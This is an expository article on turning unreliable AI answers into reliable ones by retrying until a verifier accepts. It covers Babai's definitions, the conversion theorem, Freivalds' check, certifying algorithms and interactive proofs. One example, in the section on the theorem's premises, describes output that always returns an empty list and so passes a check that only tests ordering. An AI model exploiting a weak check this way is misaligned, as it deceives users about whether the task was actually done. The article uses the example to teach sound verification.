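# Making unreliable AI answers reliable by checking and retrying: the Monte Carlo to Las Vegas conversion and its limits

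## Two kinds of randomized algorithm, and where AI models fit

A randomized algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that makes some of its choices at random. Programmers use such algorithms because they are often simpler or faster than the alternatives, although either the answer or the running time is uncertain. A *Monte Carlo algorithm* stops within a known time but may return a wrong answer. A *Las Vegas algorithm* never returns a wrong answer, but its running time varies between runs. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, resemble Monte Carlo algorithms because they also use chance to produce their output and are sometimes wrong. For many classical problems, programmers can turn a Monte Carlo algorithm into a Las Vegas algorithm by running it repeatedly until a trustworthy check accepts the result.

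A small search problem shows the difference. A list has a thousand cells, half holding a 1 and half a 0, in an unknown order, and the task is to name a cell that holds a 1. A Las Vegas algorithm opens cells at random until it finds a 1, then returns that cell's position. It needs two probes on average and might need fifteen in an unlucky run, but its answer is always right. A Monte Carlo algorithm searches the same way but makes at most ten probes, and if none of them finds a 1, it returns the tenth position anyway. It always stops on time, but about one run in 1,024 ends with a wrong answer.

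The limited version needlessly returns a wrong answer. After reading a 0 in the tenth cell, the program returns that position anyway, when it could print "no result" instead. It has that option only because reading the cell shows whether the answer is right, and many problems have no such check.

### Two definitions of Las Vegas

*Monte-Carlo algorithms in graph isomorphism testing* (Babai, 1979) introduced the term "Las Vegas algorithm" for randomized procedures whose results can be checked. It kept the older name "Monte Carlo" for procedures such as the Solovay–Strassen primality test, which uses random trials to decide whether a number is prime. When that test declares a number prime, nothing in the output lets anyone confirm it. In Babai's definitions, both kinds of algorithm compute a function F of an input x. A Monte Carlo algorithm outputs a value y, and the probability that y differs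 from F(x) is below 1/3. A Las Vegas algorithm outputs either F(x) or a question mark, so any failure is visible, and the probability of a question mark is below 1/2. The probability that ten independent runs all end in a question mark is therefore less than one in a thousand.

Babai's own algorithm tests whether two networks are the same up to a relabelling of their points. To do this, it must find the relative sizes of a chain of nested groups (collections of symmetries), which it estimates by random sampling. Babai labels this step Monte Carlo because sampling can miss something and make an estimate too small, though never too large. But the product of the true sizes is known from the start, so the algorithm multiplies its estimates and compares the result with that number. If the product falls short, at least one estimate was wrong, and the algorithm outputs a question mark. If it matches,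 every estimate was right, because no estimate can be too large to make up for one that is too small. This check ensures that the algorithm never returns a wrong result.

Textbooks have since moved to the definition at the top of this section. Motwani and Raghavan (1995), in *Randomized Algorithms*, describe a Las Vegas algorithm as one that always gives the correct solution and varies only in its running time. Fu, Jiang and Yin (2023), in *Perfect Simulation of Las Vegas Algorithms via Local Computation*, point out that the two definitions are interchangeable. If an algorithm prints a question mark when it fails, we can restart it until it prints something else, so that the answer is always right and the running time is random. Conversely, if an algorithm is always right but sometimes slow, we can stop it at a deadline and print a question mark if it has not finished. A deadline of three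 times the average running time leaves at most a third of runs unfinished, which is within Babai's limit.

Fu and his co-authors note that restarting a procedure until it succeeds reproduces exactly the distribution of its successful runs. If the procedure finds one right answer twice as often as another, the restarted version does too. Retrying an AI model this way therefore filters out failed answers but doesn't improve the ones that remain.

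Every Las Vegas algorithm also yields a Monte Carlo one, since a programmer can always replace the question mark it returns on failure with a guess. Not every Monte Carlo algorithm can be converted into a Las Vegas one, but *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) gives the usual exception, which is that the conversion works when a deterministic test of correctness exists.

### Errors on one side and on both

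For yes/no questions, it also matters which answers can be wrong. Motwani and Raghavan say a Monte Carlo algorithm has *two-sided error* if both its "yes" and its "no" can be wrong, and *one-sided error* if at least one of them is always right.

Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, has a neat example of one-sided error. Someone hands over two polynomials:

p(x) = (x − 7)(x − 3)(x − 1)(x + 2)(2x + 5)

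q(x) = 2x⁵ − 13x⁴ − 21x³ + 127x² + 121x − 210

Multiplying out the brackets would show whether the two polynomials are the same, but that is slow for long products. It is quicker to pick a random whole number and evaluate both there. At x = 11 the first gives 112,320 and the second 120,306, so they are certainly different. If the values had agreed, the polynomials might still differ, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at up to d points. If the random number comes from a range of r values, the chance that two different polynomials give the same value is at most d/r. For degree 5 and a range of 1,000, that is half a percent, and the chance of this happening in all three of three independent trials is at most about one in eight million.

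An opinion poll has two-sided error because a sample of a hundred voters can wrongly favor either candidate, so no single sample is conclusive. Repeating the poll and taking the majority result helps, but only if each run is right more than half the time. There is no guarantee that a language model meets this condition on a hard question.

### A language model as a randomized procedure

Aspnes writes a randomized algorithm as M(x, r), a machine that takes a problem x and a string of random bits r. A language model fits this form, with the prompt as the problem and the random bits determining which words come out. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats until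 it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a response with probability 0.36. A prompt fixes a distribution over all possible responses, some right and some wrong, and each new request draws from it again.

Users can often reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which controls how freely the software draws tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Answers still vary in practice, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are sending requests, and batch size changes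 the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can produce a slightly different sum, which occasionally makes a different token the most probable.

The effect on correctness is small. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that rerunning four models at this setting on 902 school mathematics problems in 6,596 wordings changed between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes, about evenly in each direction. Some users cannot choose the setting. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from medical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature parameter on Amazon's cloud service. The small amount of leftover noise is also nearly useless for retrying. If 98% of outcomes stay the same, a second attempt usually repeats the first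 one's failure, so anyone who plans to retry needs sampling with more randomness.

AI models differ from textbook randomized algorithms when it comes to the error bound. The bound d/r for the polynomial test holds for every pair of polynomials, even one an opponent chose to cause trouble, because it relies only on the randomness of the number the tester draws. Aspnes makes the same point with a card game in which a dealer hides a queen among three cards. A clever dealer can make sure the queen is found last if the player turns the cards in a fixed order, but a player who turns them in random order needs two cards on average, wherever the queen is.

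A model's benchmark score doesn't provide this protection, because it is an average over questions that someone selected. A model could score 90% by having a 90% chance of getting each question right, or by always getting nine out of ten questions right and always getting the tenth wrong. In the second case, retrying the tenth question would never produce a correct answer.

Nobody has proved a bound on a language model's error that holds for all questions, but Wadhwa and colleagues have proved bounds for single prompts. Their program explores a model's possible responses, most probable first, and adds up the probability of those that pass a fixed automatic check and those that fail. At any point, these sums give guaranteed lower and upper limits on the chance of passing. They ran it on open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, with responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. Even with responses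 this short, a test of whether code completions were secure left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model, because the limits were too far apart to tell whether the chance of passing was above or below 90%. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so the method is far from being able to handle answers of several pages.

Theorems about AI models usually assume something about the model's probability of success instead of proving a bound on it. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, assumes that the model has a nonzero probability of producing a correct solution. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) treats an AI model that writes proofs as a random procedure that outputs either a valid proof or a "no proof" symbol. The procedure never outputs a proof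 of a false statement, because the proof-checking program Rocq would reject it. It outputs a proof of a true statement with a probability that depends on the statement and the model and may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. This matches Babai's Las Vegas algorithm, where a question mark signals failure, except that Babai also requires the probability of failure to be below 1/2.

### Generator and verifier

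Suppose someone asks a model to write 8,633 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. The model replies "87 × 99". Multiplication gives 8,613, so the reply is wrong. A second attempt brings "91 × 95", which makes 8,645, and a third brings "89 × 97", which makes 8,633. (Current models manage four-digit numbers easily. With numbers of several hundred digits finding the factors can be practically impossible, while the multiplication still takes a computer a fraction of a second.)

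The model here is the *generator*, the part that produces candidate answers. The multiplication is the *verifier*, the part that accepts or rejects each candidate. In other settings, the verifier could be a test suite, a second AI model or a person. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) argues for keeping the two separate when judging a system, and supports this with an experiment on tiny logic programs. In the experiment, an exact checker tested repairs proposed by two search procedures, neither of them a language model. Blind search needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average, while a search that learned from the counterexample in each rejection needed about 10. Both eventually found a correct repair for all 2,187 targets, so the better generator reduced the number of calls but didn't change which problems could be solved.

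The *success rate*, p, is the probability that an attempt at a particular question is correct. If 30 of every 100 attempts to factor 8,633 are correct, p is 0.3 for that number. It may be near 1 for 15 and near 0 for a 600-digit number.

Two more rates describe the verifier. The *true acceptance rate*, τ (tau), is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and the *false acceptance rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Checking by multiplication has τ = 1 and f = 0, provided the verifier also requires both factors to exceed 1, which rules out "1 × 8,633". A verifier that compares only the last digit would reject 91 × 95 but accept 87 × 99, since 8,613 also ends in 3. Its f depends on the generator as well, and is higher for a model whose wrong answers tend to get the last digit right. A verifier that multiplies but also requires the smaller factor first would reject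 "97 × 89", which lowers τ and wastes attempts but leaves f at 0.

The user ultimately cares about *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts, the last-digit check passes all 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. Then f is 14/70, or 0.2, and precision is 30/44, or about 68%. Full multiplication, subject to the proviso, gives 100% precision.

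Retrying also needs a stopping rule, since attempts can't go on forever. *Abstention* means returning no answer when the verifier has accepted nothing within the budget, and it corresponds to Babai's question mark. Suppose the number is 8,641, which is prime. It has no pair of smaller factors, so the multiplication check rejects every attempt, and after fifty tries the system abstains. The user cannot tell from this whether the number is prime or the model was unlucky. Reading the abstention as "prime" turns a procedure that never errs into one with one-sided error, because an accepted pair still proves that a number is composite, but a composite number whose factors the model failed to find would be called prime.

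## Repeating until the check accepts: the theorem and its premises

Motwani and Raghavan set the conversion of a Monte Carlo algorithm into a Las Vegas algorithm as an exercise. They suppose that an algorithm takes an expected time of at most T on any input of a given size, that it gives a correct answer with probability γ (gamma), and that we can verify an answer in time t. The task is to build a procedure that is always right and takes an expected time of at most (T + t)/γ. Since γ has to hold for every input, the success rate p on a particular question may be higher than γ but never lower.

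The procedure runs the algorithm and checks its answer with a verifier. If the verifier accepts, the procedure returns the answer. Otherwise, it starts again with new random bits.

### The proof

Every answer the procedure returns is correct, because it returns only what the verifier accepts and the verifier accepts only correct answers. This holds whatever the generator's success rate, which affects only how long the procedure takes.

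The bound on time takes two steps. First, count the rounds. Each round fails with probability 1 − p, independently of the others, so the first i − 1 rounds all fail with probability (1 − p)^(i − 1). That is also the probability that round i takes place at all. Adding these probabilities over all rounds gives the expected number of rounds:

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

Statisticians call this the mean of the *geometric distribution*. It is why someone rolling a die waits six rolls on average for a six.

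The second step is to multiply the expected number of rounds, 1/p, by the average time per round, which is at most T + t. A round's time may be linked to its outcome, since a language model may write for much longer when it fails to find the answer than when it succeeds. *Wald's identity*, a standard result in probability, shows that the multiplication is valid even then. Whether round i takes place depends only on the rounds before it, and the probability that it does is (1 − p)^(i − 1). Its own running time is independent of those earlier rounds, so on average it adds at most (T + t)(1 − p)^(i − 1) to the total. Summing over all rounds gives at most (T + t)/p, which is at most (T + t)/γ.

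Suppose an attempt takes 60 seconds on average, a check takes 1 second, and p is 0.2. The expected time is 61/0.2, or 305 seconds. Suppose instead that failed attempts take 70 seconds and successful ones 20, which still averages 60. A run has four failures and one success on average, so it spends 280 seconds on failed attempts, 20 on the successful one, and 5 on checks, which is again 305 seconds.

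### A limit on attempts

Individual runs vary widely around that average. In the example, 59% of runs succeed within four attempts, while 1.2% have no success after twenty, since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.012. Getting the chance of failure below one in a thousand takes 31 attempts, and below one in a million takes 62. In general, ln(1/δ)/p attempts are enough to reduce the chance of failure to δ, so each further tenfold reduction requires the same number of extra attempts.

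Past failures also don't change the expected number of further attempts. After twenty failures it is still five, provided p really is 0.2. Someone who doesn't know p should take such a run of failures as a sign that p is lower.

If the number of attempts is capped, the procedure sometimes abstains. With a cap of twenty, it returns a correct answer 98.8% of the time and otherwise returns nothing. Even a cap of four would satisfy Babai's definition of a Las Vegas algorithm, because the chance of returning nothing would be 41%, below his limit of 1/2.

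Limiting the length of each attempt can also reduce the total time. Motwani and Raghavan mention work by Alt, Guibas, Mehlhorn, Karp and Wigderson on aborting attempts that run past a set time and starting again. If half of all attempts succeed in ten seconds and the other half run for an hour and then fail, plain retrying takes about an hour on average. With a ten-second limit, the average is twenty seconds.

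### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

The theorem assumes a verifier that is never wrong, but some of the best checks are themselves randomized. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, by the school method takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. Suppose someone claims that a table C equals AB. Freivalds' check draws a column r of n random 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r.

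Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the proposed product C has 51 as its last entry. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94), so C is wrong. If r is (1, 0), both A(Br) and Cr are (19, 43), and the check misses the error. The check detects the error for two of the four possible columns r.

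At least half of the columns r expose the error in a wrong C of any size. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. Multiplying the row containing d by r gives d times the jth entry of r, plus an amount that depends only on r's other entries. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two choices makes it zero. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 2^−k.

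Each round needs three multiplications of a table by a column, about 3n² steps in all. For n = 1,000 that is three million steps, compared with a billion for the school method. Twenty rounds take sixty million steps and leave a chance of error below one in a million. Drawing r's entries from a larger range reduces the error further. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for verifying language-model computations run on someone else's machine, draws them from a finite field F (a finite set of numbers with its own arithmetic), where the chance of error after one round is at most one divided by the size of F. *Maverick* also notes that if the task is to multiply a table by a single column, the check takes as much work as the multiplication.

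A procedure that retries until Freivalds' check accepts is therefore not quite a Las Vegas algorithm. The check never rejects a correct product, so τ is 1, but f is up to 2^−k instead of 0. This bound holds for every wrong product, even one designed to pass the check, as long as the designer cannot see r in advance.

A check that uses no randomness could remove the remaining error. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) gives a deterministic method that takes about n² steps if at most one entry is wrong. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) extends this to up to n wrong entries for tables of whole numbers. Both methods assume a limit on how many mistakes the producer makes. A deterministic check that handles any number of errors in near-quadratic time was still a research goal when *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) appeared.

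For decades it was also unclear whether checking a product had to take fewer steps than computing it. When Freivalds published, the fastest known multiplication method took about n^2.81 steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the exponent was down to about 2.371 by 2024 and that many researchers expected it to reach 2, which would have left the check with almost no advantage. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, and *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) states that the right answer is finally known. Because 9/4 is above 2, checking takes fewer steps than computing for large enough tables. The guaranteed gap grows with n but is modest, since n^2.25 is only ten times n² when n is 10,000.

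### Minimum cut, a problem without a fast check

Other problems had a fast Monte Carlo algorithm long before anyone could confirm its answers quickly. A *minimum cut* of a network is the smallest set of links whose removal splits it apart, such as the fewest cables whose failure would divide a computer network in two. Motwani and Raghavan present David Karger's algorithm for finding one. It picks a link at random and merges the two points at its ends, keeping their links to the rest of the network. It repeats this until only two points remain, and the links between them are its candidate for the minimum cut.

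The candidate is a minimum cut if the algorithm never picked one of that cut's links. Suppose the network has n points and the minimum cut has k links. Every point has at least k links, because otherwise cutting that point off would be a smaller cut. The network therefore has at least kn/2 links, so the first pick hits one of the k with probability at most 2/n. The risk rises as the network shrinks, but multiplying the chances of a miss at every step shows that the cut survives with probability at least 2/(n(n − 1)). For a hundred points, this bound is one in 4,950.

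We can make the algorithm much more reliable by running it many times and keeping the smallest cut. After n²/2 runs, or 5,000 for a hundred points, the chance of having missed the minimum is below 1/e, about 37%, and after 35,000 runs it is below 0.1%. The chance never reaches zero, though, and the user can't tell when to stop. Counting the links in a cut is easy, but confirming that no smaller cut exists is harder. An MIT lecture slide summarizes the position at the time as "No fast min-cut check known (flow slow!)". "Flow" refers to older methods that compute how much traffic a network can carry. They could confirm the minimum, but they took longer than Karger's algorithm.

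By 1996 Karger had a version whose running time was nearly proportional to the number of links, and he asked whether a deterministic algorithm could match it. For networks whose links have different weights, *Minimum Cut in O(m log² n) Time* (2019) still listed a deterministic "or at least Las Vegas" algorithm of that speed as an open problem. *Deterministic Min-cut in Poly-logarithmic Max-flows* (2021) gave the first speed-up for general networks, deterministic or Las Vegas, since the early 1990s. *Deterministic Mincut in Almost-Linear Time* (Li, 2021) came close to Karger's speed by removing the randomness from his methods, and *Deterministic Near-Linear Time Minimum Cut in Weighted Graphs* (2024) reached near-linear time. In theory, anyone who needs a guaranteed minimum cut can now compute it in nearly the time the randomized method takes, without checking or retrying.

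A deterministic algorithm doesn't always replace the randomized one. Aspnes gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Researchers eventually found a reasonably fast deterministic method, but programmers still use the randomized Miller–Rabin test because it is faster, and they accept its tiny chance of error.

### What repetition can do without a check

If a yes/no algorithm can be wrong in both directions, the classical remedy is to run it repeatedly and take the majority answer. Motwani and Raghavan define BPP as the class of problems for which a fast algorithm is right with probability at least 3/4 on every input. If that probability is exactly 3/4, a majority vote over 11 runs is wrong 3.4% of the time, and one over 33 runs is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The number of runs needed depends heavily on how far the success rate is above one half. An algorithm that is right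 51% of the time needs about 24,000 runs to bring the error below 0.1%. If the success rate is only guaranteed to be above one half, the margin may shrink exponentially as inputs get longer, and the number of runs soon becomes impractical.

Voting therefore requires a much better generator than checking does. With a success rate of 0.2 on a yes/no question, taking more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win, while with a sound check, 31 attempts bring the chance of failure below one in a thousand. If there are many possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common. For example, if an algorithm is right 30% of the time, the right answer wins the vote in the long run as long as each wrong answer comes up less often.

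Two algorithms with opposite one-sided errors can together give certainty without a separate check. Suppose the first never gives a wrong "yes", the second never gives a wrong "no", and each gives its reliable answer at least half the time when that answer is right. We run both in each round and stop when the first gives "yes" or the second gives "no", since either result is certain to be correct. In each round, the algorithm that can reliably give the right answer has at least an even chance of doing so, so the expected number of rounds is at most two.

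Complexity theorists write this as ZPP = RP ∩ co-RP. RP and co-RP are the classes of problems with fast algorithms of the first and second kind, and ZPP is the class with fast Las Vegas algorithms. Fast means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Conversely, every problem in ZPP is also in both RP and co-RP. If a Las Vegas algorithm is stopped at twice its mean running time, it will have finished in at least half of its runs. Printing "no" for the unfinished runs gives an algorithm of the first kind, and printing "yes" gives one of the second.

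This would repair the factoring procedure that abstained on the prime number 8,641, provided it had a partner that can prove numbers prime.

Aspnes writes that there are good reasons to suspect that every problem in ZPP, RP, co-RP and BPP also has a fast deterministic algorithm. This was still unproved for BPP, the largest of the four classes, in October 2026, when Aaronson (2026) listed it in *Podcast about the Topic* among the questions missing from OpenAI's release of several hundred mathematical results.

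### The five premises

The conversion theorem depends on five premises. Textbook problems often satisfy all of them, but for AI systems each one needs checking.

1. The generator has a positive success rate on every input. If p is 0 for some question, the loop never ends, and a good average doesn't help. Suppose p is 0.39 on half of all questions and 0.01 on the other half. The average is 0.2, as in the example above, but the expected number of attempts on a random question is 51 instead of 5, and the expected time is 52 minutes instead of five.

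2. Each attempt uses fresh randomness. Most programs get their random numbers from a formula with a starting value called a seed, and Aspnes notes that running a program twice with the same seed gives the same result. A procedure that restarts with the same seed repeats its first failure forever. Full independence is more than the proof requires, though. It is enough that, whatever has happened so far, the next attempt succeeds with probability at least γ and takes an expected time of at most T. Showing a model its rejected answers is therefore allowed, as long as they don't push its success rate below γ.

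3. The verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. The guarantee of correctness rests on this premise alone. Rejecting correct answers does less harm: a verifier that turns down half of them doubles the expected time in the example to 610 seconds, but everything it accepts is still right. Freivalds' check comes close enough to soundness for most purposes, because more rounds make its error as small as the user likes. Few verifiers of AI answers have an error that anyone can reduce this way.

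4. The check is cheap. The procedure pays for a check in every round, including the failed ones. If a person needs an hour to review each answer in the example, the expected time rises from 305 seconds to just over five hours, nearly all of it spent on reviewing. And if checking an answer takes as long as working it out, as with the older flow methods for minimum cut, we might as well work it out.

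5. The specification describes what the user wants. The theorem takes the meaning of "correct" as given. For a matrix product that is harmless, because "C equals AB" is the whole requirement. But suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the verifier checks only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes every time.

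## Answers that carry their own proof: certificates and interactive proofs

A sorting program that always returns an empty list fails once the verifier also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input. *Certificates* can make this extra check fast. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey article, notes that comparing the two lists directly is essentially as hard as sorting, so the program also returns the position each number had in the input. If the input is 7, 3, 5, the program returns the sorted list 3, 5, 7 and the positions 2, 3, 1, because 3 was second in the input, 5 was third and 7 was first. The verifier looks up each position, compares the numbers and checks that no position appears twice. This takes time proportional to the length of the list.

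The list of positions is a certificate. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a *certifying algorithm* as one that takes an input x and returns an output y with a witness w, which is another word for a certificate. A separate program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x. The checker must be simple, and so must the explanation of why a valid w proves the answer. Users don't need to know how the algorithm found w, or why a suitable w always exists.

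Checking the answer to a yes/no question can be faster than computing it only if the program outputs something more than the answer. McConnell and colleagues point out that if a fast checker could judge a bare "yes", we could answer the question just as fast by giving the checker a "yes" and seeing whether it accepts.

A checker for witnesses can also serve as the verifier in the conversion theorem. The success rate p is then the probability that an attempt produces both a correct answer and a valid witness, which may be lower than the probability of a correct answer alone.

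### Two worked examples

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. A certifying program returns 18 together with the numbers 4 and −5, and the checker confirms two things:

- 18 divides both numbers, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
- 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The checker must test both that the answer divides the two numbers and that it equals the given integer combination of them. The wrong answer 9 divides both numbers, but every integer combination of them is a multiple of 18, so no witness exists for 9. The wrong answer 36 equals 8 × 252 − 10 × 198, but it does not divide 198.

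Finding the witness takes little extra work. Euclid's method divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. 252 divided by 198 leaves 54, 198 divided by 54 leaves 36, and 54 divided by 36 leaves 18. Working backward gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 × 54 − 198 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198.

The other example is a yes/no question. A teacher wants to split a class into two groups so that no two children who quarrel are in the same group. This is possible only if the network of quarrels is *bipartite*, meaning that we can color its points with two colors so that every link joins different colors. The certificate for "yes" is the coloring, here the two lists of names. The certificate for "no" is a ring with an odd number of children, in which each child quarrels with the next and the last quarrels with the first. If Ann, Ben, Cem, Dora and Eli form such a ring and Ann goes into group 1, then Ben must go into 2, Cem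 into 1, Dora into 2 and Eli into 1. But Eli and Ann quarrel, so they can't both be in group 1.

To find one of the two certificates, the program puts one child in group 1, everyone that child quarrels with in group 2, and so on, recording which child led to each placement. If two quarreling children end up in the same group, the program traces both placements back until they meet, which gives an odd ring. A theorem guarantees that every network without a two-coloring contains an odd ring, but the teacher only needs to understand why an odd ring rules out a split.

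### An error in a checker

Certifying algorithms became a design principle because of a bug. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher were developing LEDA, a software library for problems on networks and in geometry. In 1991 they added a program that tested whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took days to find the bug. They concluded that a program should give a proof with each answer that users can easily check, and rewrote the test to do so.

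The checkers are much shorter than the programs they check. McConnell and colleagues count 900 lines for the drawing test and 130 for its checkers. For *maximum matching*, which means pairing up as many points as possible along the links of a network, they count 280 lines for the program and 26 for checking.

Even so, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, report that a published version of the matching checker contained a logic error. They describe matching in terms of a dating service, which wants to arrange as many dates as possible between compatible clients. Suppose Ann is compatible with Ben, Ben with Cat, and Cat with Dan. The best solution is two dates, Ann with Ben and Cat with Dan. As a certificate, the program labels Ben and Cat with a 1. Every possible date involves at least one of them and neither can go on two dates at once, so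 there can't be more than two dates. (In general, the certificates also use other labels.)

The checker confirmed that the labels covered every link and that the number of dates equaled the limit the labels implied, but it never tested whether the proposed dates were a matching. It would have accepted Ann with Ben and Ben with Cat, which is also two dates but double-books Ben.

Alkassar and colleagues then rewrote the corrected checker in C and used two verification tools to prove that it accepts only maximum matchings. Proving the same about the matching program itself would have been much harder. A short checker for AI answers is also easier to verify than the model, but it may still not test everything it should.

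### Claims with no known short certificate

When a search succeeds, what it found can serve as the certificate. *Satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A setting that works proves a "yes". A "no" is a claim about every possible setting, and with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ of them. Many programs for this problem can write a proof of "no" that a checker can follow step by step, but *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* notes that nobody can guarantee the proof will be reasonably short. If every "no" had a proof whose length was bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Proofs written for a proof checker such as Lean are also certificates, and they too can be very long.

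Claims that something is optimal have the same problem. A delivery route through fifty cities proves that a route of that length exists, but not that it is the shortest. Some optimality claims do have short certificates, such as the labels for maximum matching. To claim that 8,641 is prime is also to claim that something doesn't exist, in this case a pair of smaller factors, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. But matching and primality each needed their own theorem.

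McConnell and colleagues give a general construction in which the witness consists of the program's text, a formal proof that the program is correct, and a complete record of its run. They admit that this isn't practical, since programmers mostly want certificates for programs they haven't proved correct. Checking the record also means retracing the whole computation.

### Checking a program by asking it again

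Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a way to check programs without certificates. As McConnell and colleagues describe it, a *program checker* tests a program's answer to one question and may run the program on other questions as part of the test. With high probability, the checker accepts if the program is right on every input and rejects if the answer being tested is wrong. If that answer is right but the program errs on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

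One of their checkers deals with the problem Babai studied, whether two networks are the same up to a relabeling of their points. Suppose the program outputs "different" for networks A and B. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program on A and the shuffled network. A program that is right on every input answers "same" if the checker picked A and "different" if it picked B. But if A and B are the same, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. After twenty rounds, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong "different" is about one in a million.

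Certification differs from program checking in two ways. A certifying algorithm produces a witness with every answer, which most programs don't, and McConnell and colleagues insist that the checker be simple, whereas Blum and Kannan allow complicated checkers and assume they are correct. Blum and Kannan also assume that the program is a fixed function, whose answer to one question doesn't depend on earlier questions. A language model that remembers the conversation may violate this assumption. Cross-examining one model with another also carries no guarantee unless each question has a known chance of exposing an error.

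### Interactive proofs

Shuffling the networks works even against an opponent that remembers every earlier question and has unlimited computing power, because the shuffled network doesn't contain the information it would need. *Interactive proofs* build on this idea. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985, as did Babai independently. A fast, trusted verifier exchanges messages with a powerful, untrusted *prover* and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The protocol must have two properties:

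- *Completeness:* if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it. In the simplest version this always succeeds.
- *Soundness:* if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with a probability above some small number s.

The false acceptance rate f is therefore at most s for every possible generator, including one designed to deceive.

Interactive proofs can also check claims that no solution exists. Suppose a prover claims that the formula "x or y" has no solution, although it is true for three of the four settings of x and y. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the formula becomes the polynomial f(x, y) = x + y − xy, which equals 1 for every solution and 0 otherwise. (Here f is the polynomial, not the false acceptance rate.) The prover is therefore claiming that f adds up to 0 over the four settings. The verifier and prover work with remainders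 after division by the prime 997.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y with x left open, f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The true expression is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 instead of the claimed 0, so an honest reply would expose the false claim. The prover has to send something else, say the constant 0.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 40. The prover is now committed to f(40, 0) + f(40, 1) = 0, when the true sum is 41. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the prover had at most one chance in 997 that its false expression would give the true value.
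3. The verifier asks for f(40, y) with y left open. The true expression, 40 − 39y, would again expose the prover, which sends another false one, say 0. The verifier picks y = 7 at random and calculates f(40, 7) = 40 + 7 − 280 = −233 itself. This isn't 0, so it rejects the claim.

The probability that the false claim gets through is at most 2/997, or 0.2%, and a larger prime lowers it. A formula with 100 variables needs 100 rounds like these, instead of a sum over 10³⁰ settings. The random choices have to stay secret until the prover has replied. If the prover had known that x would be 40, it could have sent a line that passed the test at 0 and 1 and gave the true value, 41, at 40, and then answered truthfully after that.

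Adi Shamir extended this technique to show that every problem solvable with memory bounded by a power of the input's length has an interactive proof. Software tools are now starting to use these proofs. For example, *iSMC* (2026) is a model checker with interactive certification. A model checker is a program that tests whether a system can ever violate a given requirement.

### Doubly-efficient proofs and debate

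The honest prover in the last protocol may have to add up an enormous number of terms, which no AI model could do. In a *doubly-efficient* interactive proof, the honest prover needs only polynomial time, roughly what the computation itself takes, and the verifier needs far less. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum built one whose verifier's time depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of sequential steps in the computation, and much less on the total work.

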